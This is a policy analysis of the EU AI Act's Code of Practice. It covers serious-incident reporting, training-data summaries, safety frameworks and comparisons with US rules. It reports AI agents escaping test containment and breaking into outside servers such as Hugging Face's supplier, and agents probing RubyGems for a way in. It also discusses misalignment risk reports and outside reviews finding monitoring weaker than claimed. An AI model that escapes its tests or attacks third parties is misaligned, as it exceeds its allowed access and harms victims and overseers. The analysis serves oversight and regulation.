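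On 9 October the Act's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring and recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI). The European Commission lists these topics but does not describe the discussion. Euronews reported that the experts were worried that leading laboratories have inadequate security and safety practices and that many incidents may go unreported. The RubyGems case gives the second worry some support, since the public learned of it four months late and from outsiders.

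Stanciuc reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that the Commission may treat the summer's break-ins as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is the possible ground for a case most open to objection under Article 2(8), because it concerns what the companies did before anything escaped. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also happened before the Commission could impose fines. Soares reports that an association of small technology companies called this coincidence "uncomfortable". A fine for a breach that ended before August would probably face a legal challenge. A failure to report might be easier to punish, since it arguably continues until the company reports.

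### What counts as a serious incident?

Even if the Act covers testing, a provider has to report only "serious incidents". Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Herbosch sits on the Scientific Panel, whose members serve in a personal capacity.

The definition in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, has three elements: an AI system must have an incident or malfunction, this must directly or indirectly lead to harm, and the harm must be of a listed kind. The first is easily met. Although the definition refers to a system and Article 55 to a model, an agent is a model with tools added, so it counts as a system. The other two are harder to meet.

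The table applies the listed harms to the three cases. It also includes serious cybersecurity breaches, which appear in the Code but not in the Act's definition.

| Harm | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | None reported | None reported | None reported |
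| Breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | Possible | Possible | Unlikely on OpenAI's account |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable | Arguable | Unlikely on OpenAI's account |
| Serious cybersecurity breach (Code only) | Yes | Probably | Disputed |

The third row depends mainly on personal data, which EU law protects as a fundamental right. The fourth depends on whether a break-in damages property if the victim still has all its files. The closest official guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers high-risk systems and so applies to general-purpose models only by analogy. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the draft makes an infringement of fundamental rights reportable only if it is significant and large-scale. For property, Taylor Wessing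 (2025) lists the permanence of the damage among the relevant factors. Both tests could exclude a break-in that the victim noticed and repaired quickly.

The Hugging Face break-in was plainly a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. Under the Act alone, the Commission would have to show large-scale interference with rights or serious harm to property. Euronews reported that the incident affected customers in the EU, which helps to show interference with rights, but Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited, which makes serious harm to property harder to show.

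For Anthropic, severity matters most, but little about it is public. The victims' location also matters, because taking data from a company outside Europe with no European customers would probably not breach EU law. This may be why the Commission asked both companies in November where the EU had been affected.

Whether OpenAI had to report the RubyGems incident depends on the words "leads to". By OpenAI's account, its agents caused no harm, so it had nothing to report. The researchers' account is that the agents looked for a way in, but a failed attempt wouldn't lead to harm either. Only a successful attack would clearly have been reportable. If one did occur and OpenAI first learned of it from the researchers on 11 September, the Code's deadline would have been 16 September, two days before Euractiv published the spokesperson's confirmation that no report had arrived. Soares says the Act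 required a report, but Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

The definition therefore makes reporting depend partly on luck. Suppose two agents escape from tests in the same way. One reaches a server with the health records of 100,000 Europeans and copies them, and the other reaches an empty server. Both escapes reveal the same weakness in how the developers contain their models, but only the first is likely to be a serious incident. The Commission's draft guidance describes reporting for high-risk systems as an early warning system, but when the definition requires serious harm, the warning often comes too late.

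### If the developer had not signed

OpenAI and Anthropic are both signatories. A non-signatory in the systemic-risk tier would still have to report serious incidents, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a reporting template for providers in that tier. But a non-signatory would not have accepted the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches or its five-day deadline. It could conclude that the Hugging Face break-in caused none of the four harms in the Act, and file nothing. The AI Office might disagree, but it would have to learn of the incident some other way.

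If OpenAI had stayed silent, the AI Office would probably still have heard of the attack, since Hugging Face announced it first. But Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous agent, and the public learned whose agent it was only when OpenAI disclosed it five days later. Without that disclosure, the AI Office might have known that an AI system had attacked a European company's supplier but not which developer to question. It could have sent requests to all of them, and a false answer could lead to a fine, but that would have taken longer.

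The Office would also have had less to compare the answers with. When something goes wrong at a signatory, the Office can check whether the company followed its own Safety and Security Framework. It would have to request such a document from a non-signatory after the event, and there might not be one. A non-signatory can also argue more easily that the duties don't cover testing, because it hasn't signed a document that covers a model's whole life.

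The RubyGems case shows that signing the Code does not guarantee reporting, since OpenAI had accepted every relevant commitment and the AI Office still received no formal report. Signing would have made the biggest difference in a case like Hugging Face, where the attack was serious but did not clearly cause any of the harms in the Act.

### How to close the gap

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, makes the most direct proposals. It recommends that reporting rules in the EU and in American states cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The first change would cover an agent that escapes and reaches an empty server. The second would settle most of the dispute about testing.

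GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, which the EU does not require, and more reliable ways to establish whose agent was responsible. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix what went wrong and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Sharing lessons matters for a common floor because, if three developers make the same mistake in containing their models, each currently has to discover it alone.

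Wider reporting could discourage developers from looking for problems. A company that monitors its tests carefully will find more near misses than a careless one, and will look worse if it has to report them all. GovAI therefore suggests piloting "safe harbour" arrangements that reward early and candid reports. The Commission's template already states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't protect the company from a fine.

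Arnold and Llerena, writing mainly about American state laws, would base reporting on how much the authorities can learn about risk from an event, without requiring proof of harm. They also recommend periodic reports on unreleased models, in which a company could group minor events. Only the most severe events would require a report within days. They warn that if a duty applies only when a company carries out a risk assessment, the law must set minimum requirements for that assessment, or companies will have a reason to skip it.

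Some of these changes need no new law. The Commission could issue guidance on serious incidents for general-purpose models, explaining when a break-in counts as serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The next version of the Code could extend signatories' obligations to near misses. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab told Soares that regulators should clarify what safeguards they can require, which might include restricting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem. The incidents also cross borders. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident is serious enough for international coordination.

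Guidance cannot remove Article 2(8), however. Only the European Parliament and the member states can amend it, for example by stating that the research exclusion does not affect the duties in Article 55. The amendment would have to keep a university experimenting with a small model exempt. Even with that change, a developer that never offered a model in Europe would have no duties there.

Another proposal is to make developers pay for the damage. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for EU rules on AI liability after an earlier proposal was withdrawn, and a debate over who should be responsible for harm during testing. Existing law may not be enough. Gori points out that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will, which is how a developer would naturally describe an escaped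 agent. A stricter rule would give developers a financial reason to contain their models during tests, but a court case usually produces evidence only after someone has been harmed.

The Commission seems in no hurry to change the law. In September a spokesperson said that the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. If the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic over the summer's incidents, the company could challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which would have to decide what Article 2(8) excludes. That could take years, and until then developers can plan their tests around whichever reading of the article suits them.

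## Has the Code changed what developers do?

Developers have published many more compliance documents since August 2025. But much of this material appeared only around the time fines became possible, and companies that had refused to sign the Code published similar documents. There is less evidence that the Code has made developers test or protect their models better, partly because they send the most informative documents to the AI Office in confidence.

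### Training-data summaries

The public summary of training content is the easiest document to compare over time, because it is new and anyone can count the published summaries. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty to publish them began. They found five, none from a major provider. The AI Accountability Lab, where two of the three researchers work, has continued the count.

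| Date of count | Summaries found | Models that seem to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Latest count | 80 | 46 |

The 80 summaries come from 28 providers. Signatories were not noticeably quicker to publish than other providers. In December 2025, the advocacy group Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models without meaningful summaries, although all three had signed the Code. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, which Tech Policy Press published in March 2026, still found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

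The number of public summaries rose sharply around 2 August 2026, when fines became possible. xAI, which hadn't signed the relevant chapter, published its first summary in July. Five days after enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. The Commission then contacted companies that had published no summary, and the Lab now also lists ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. This timing suggests that the prospect of a fine did more to get companies to publish than either the legal duty alone or a signature on the Code.

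The counts are imperfect evidence for this, because companies also released more models and the Lab may have found summaries it had missed earlier. Coverage has not improved either. In August, 39 of the 59 models that the Lab thought needed a summary had one (66 percent), compared with 80 of 126 (63 percent) in the latest count. The Lab had meanwhile planned to count closely related models separately, which may account for some of the missing summaries.

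Most summaries are not very detailed. Blankvoort and colleagues assess them with 242 questions about qualities such as completeness, clarity and ease of access. Of the 64 summaries graded so far, 11 got a B+ or better for usefulness and 27 got a D+ or worse. All 14 from OpenAI and Anthropic got a D+.

The AI Accountability Lab describes what was missing in August. No provider named the websites it had crawled, though the template calls for them. Most providers that used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, didn't give the version, so nobody can look up which pages they trained on. Mistral left out the names of its crawlers, which website owners need to block them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering out illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did.

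The Lab sees this as box-ticking. That seems fair for omissions as simple as a version number, and the high grades of small open projects show that a provider can fill in the template well. But those projects mostly have nothing to hide, while a large developer may be facing lawsuits over the same data. The template is also part of the problem. Maynard points out that its size bands often put very different models in the same group.

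### Safety frameworks before the Code

Safety frameworks are harder to credit to the Code because most leading developers already had one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and twelve had done so by late 2025. OpenAI's framework dates from 2023. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published the same month as the Code, compares the Code's safety measures with existing company practices.

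*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed assessment of these frameworks. It scores the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. Both companies have signed the whole Code. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, so immature science was not the only reason for the low scores.

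Several of the weakest areas are ones that the Code covers:

- Most companies scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks.
- All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate.
- Seven scored zero on internal audit.
- The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero.

The Code therefore had plenty of room to change company practice. The study came out in December 2025, four months after the duties began, so it is an early baseline rather than a measurement from before the Code. It also scores what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. For example, a developer could have an excellent internal auditor without mentioning it.

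### Signatories and non-signatories since then

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies more broadly. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, test results and a company survey. The previous edition came out in December 2025.

| Company | Signed the Code? | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
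|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | C |
| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | F | F |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | D | F | D |
| Meta | No | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | No | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F | F |

On the index's scale, where an A is worth 4 points, the four full signatories average 1.82 and the four companies that signed nothing average 0.89. But the three leading American signatories were already ahead in December 2025, and Mistral, also a signatory, has the lowest score of all nine companies. Signing the Code is itself one of the index's 37 indicators, which gives signatories a small advantage.

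Changes in grades over time are more informative. None of the three signatories graded in both editions improved, while Meta, which didn't sign, did. xAI, which signed the chapter on safety, fell to an F, and the reviewers saw no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. The two editions came out seven months apart, both after August 2025, so they can't show what happened when the duties began, and a change of a third of a grade may be noise. Still, if signing had a strong effect, these grades should show some sign of it.

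*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the use of language models in German public administration, has a larger sample but a narrower scope. It scored the transparency of 39 models from 13 providers. Eighteen of the models came from four signatories (Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI). Signatories' models averaged 27.6 and the others 26.3. Nearly all of the difference came from documents about how customers may use a model, which companies that sell access need anyway. Signatories were no more open about training data or computing costs.

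Companies have also changed one demanding promise since signing. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger threshold. Some made pausing depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

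The Code still requires signatories to hold back a model whose risks they find unacceptable, but it also lets them rewrite the criteria for deciding this. Three signatories and the main non-signatory changed their commitments to hold back such models, all in the same direction. They cited competitors as a reason, as the prisoner's dilemma would predict if developers did not trust the law to bind their rivals.

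### What caused the changes?

Judging by the companies' own accounts, the Code has played a modest role. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before fines became possible, describes how the company's practices fit the Code. Most of the safety practices it mentions predate the Code, including testing before release, system cards (public reports on a model's abilities and risks) and outside testers. The main new item is the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May to explain how its practices match both California's law and the Code. OpenAI describes its older framework as the foundation and the new one as a document "focused on specific regulatory obligations".

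It isn't possible to tell from that document which of the two laws made OpenAI write it, and the same problem applies to the other companies. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as European and American deadlines approached. California's law had taken effect in January 2026, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in August.

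One way to separate the causes is to look for measures that only the Code requires. Harmful manipulation is a good candidate because it is one of the Code's four compulsory risks but is not a catastrophic risk under California's law. Google DeepMind has added manipulation to its framework, and OpenAI's new document covers it. This is probably the best public sign that the Code has influenced what developers put in these documents. Meta has added loss of control, but this is much weaker evidence because California's law covers it too.

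A second way is to compare companies that have different legal duties. California's heavier duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A developer with a model of 3 × 10^25 operations and revenue of $300 million would have Europe's duties for systemic-risk models but not California's heavier ones. If such companies improved as much as OpenAI did, California's law could not be the reason. Mistral, which is based in France, is perhaps the nearest case among the graded companies, and it has not published a full safety framework. This is not encouraging, although it doesn't breach the Code, which requires developers to give the full document only to the AI Office.

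The most convincing evidence would be a release that a developer delayed or changed because of the Code. OpenAI's account doesn't mention one. The AI Office could look for such cases in the Model Reports it holds. It could also publish how many models each year had an independent evaluation before release, without naming anyone.

Comparing Meta with the signatories can at best show the effect of signing the Code, not the effect of the Act, because Meta has the same legal duties in Europe as they do. Meta is also covered by California's law, and it has accepted outside scrutiny without signing the Code. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Meta is also only one company, and it shifted from open models towards closed ones during the same period. Its better grade could reflect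 the law, its new products or a wish to look responsible after refusing to sign. A fair test would look at commitments specific to the Code, such as the deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, across several non-signatories.

### Do the documents amount to assurance?

Even if the Code has caused developers to write more, assurance requires evidence that others can check, and there is very little of it at the lower end of the market. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined a snapshot, up to 3 September 2026, of the cards (description pages) that publishers write for what they share on Hugging Face. Of 1,394 cards that named the AI Act, 1,128 (81 percent) did so mostly in short statements about compliance or responsibility, which typically said who was responsible for complying but not how to comply. Some publishers may document their compliance without naming the Act, so the study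 can't measure compliance itself.

Anthropic's risk reports are a much harder test because they are among the most detailed documents any developer publishes. But Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations under the company's own scaling policy. They found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe.

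By August 2026 the rating for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, had risen from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page report, also reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters that it had not noticed earlier. This disclosure counts in the report's favour, since Anthropic would have left it out of a report written purely for show.

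Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument on misalignment into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and another is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others concern whether monitoring and security would prevent harm if a model did misbehave. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which can hardly count as an independent check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

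Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR, the evaluation organisation. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

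The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited stops holding when models improve. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that a model is seriously misaligned and a 1 percent chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.1 percent. If a successor is just as likely to be misaligned but would have a 20 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk is 2 percent. That is 20 times higher, even though the evidence about the model's goals is as good as before.

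Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the section on AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Six months earlier, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that the corresponding section of the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion.

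The reviewer's greater access did not give outside readers more evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That motive is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement.

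By this report's definition, these documents are partial assurance. An outsider checked the evidence, disagreed in public and found weaknesses that the public version didn't reveal. But the check depended on Anthropic's permission, and it supported the conclusion for a different reason from the one a regulator would want. The AI Office is in a stronger position than the public because it receives Model Reports almost unredacted, but it probably can't match METR's scrutiny across every provider. If Anthropic, which has the highest grade, can't yet rule out misalignment, complete documents from the other providers would not establish that their models are safe.

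### Do developers apply the same measures worldwide?

OpenAI publishes one governance framework for both California and Europe, and the index describes updates to company-wide frameworks. This fits the expectation that evidence about a model is hard to confine to one region. But it is weak evidence for a Brussels effect, because the companies had worldwide frameworks before the Code.

Training data disclosure is a better test because California has its own law on it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) explains that the state's AB 2013 requires developers to post high-level summaries of the datasets used to train their generative AI. If companies found it convenient to follow the strictest rule everywhere, they could have filled in the EU template and used it in both the EU and California.

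Developers disclosed what each law required, when it required it, much as websites did with their privacy policies under the GDPR. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported on 22 January that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed general descriptions that closely followed the wording of the California law. At that time no major provider had published the EU summary. Californians can also read the European summaries, so the information reaches them even if developers do not extend the EU practice to California.

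### American state laws

California's SB 53 is the closest American counterpart to the Code's safety chapter. Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain that the law requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risk from models they use internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

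New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has passed a law as well.

SB 53 goes further than the Code in two ways. It requires large developers to publish the framework itself, whereas the Code requires at most a published summary. It also clearly covers internal use, which is in dispute in Europe. The Code is more demanding on most other points. It requires independent evaluation, with some exceptions, while SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. The Code also sets a minimum level of security against theft. For a company the size of Alphabet, the maximum fine backing the Code is thousands of times higher than the maximum under SB 53.

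The resemblance is not good evidence that California copied Brussels. Its legislature was already debating SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in February 2024, months before the experts began drafting the Code. California and Brussels both seem to have built on the frameworks that companies were publishing anyway. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they take account of international standards, so a company could cite the Code there, but complying with the Code does not substitute for complying with the law. For incident reports, the state may recognise equivalent federal rules but not foreign ones. The overlap saves companies some writing, as OpenAI's joint document shows, but they must satisfy each authority separately.

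### Early access for the US government

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. But that month, export controls imposed on Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release took the model offline, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, according to the index. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

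| | EU Act and Code | California's SB 53 | US federal arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials first see detailed evidence | By release, or up to 15 business days later | At release, with the public | Up to 30 days before release |
| Who sets the content | The Act, with detail in the Code | The law, with detail left to the developer | Terms not public |
| Outside testing | Required, with exceptions | Disclosed if used | By the government |
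| Strongest sanction | Withdrawal, or a fine of 3 percent of turnover | $1 million per violation | Export controls that stop a release |

The federal arrangement is better timed than the European one, since officials can examine a model before the public has it. The government can also impose a sanction quickly, and has already done so. But the arrangement is a poor basis for a common minimum. Outsiders can't find out what the government tests or what it accepts, as The Information reported in November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, so a developer can't tell whether its rival faced the same questions. A later administration could also change the arrangement without changing any law.

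### One floor or several?

There are currently several sets of minimum standards, all of which include a written safety framework and reports of serious incidents. A large American developer that sells in Europe has to deal with all of them. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights may deal only with the European standards, and mainly with their documentation requirements. Companies that already had safety frameworks are therefore subject to more of these standards than the competitors they worry about.

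Congress could merge the American rules into one federal law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft of a federal AI bill by Anthropic that would have replaced much state law. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have removed so many state rules. A federal law with California's duty to publish and Europe's external evaluation would bring the American and European systems much closer, while a weak one could leave the Code as the only detailed set of safety duties American developers have to answer for.
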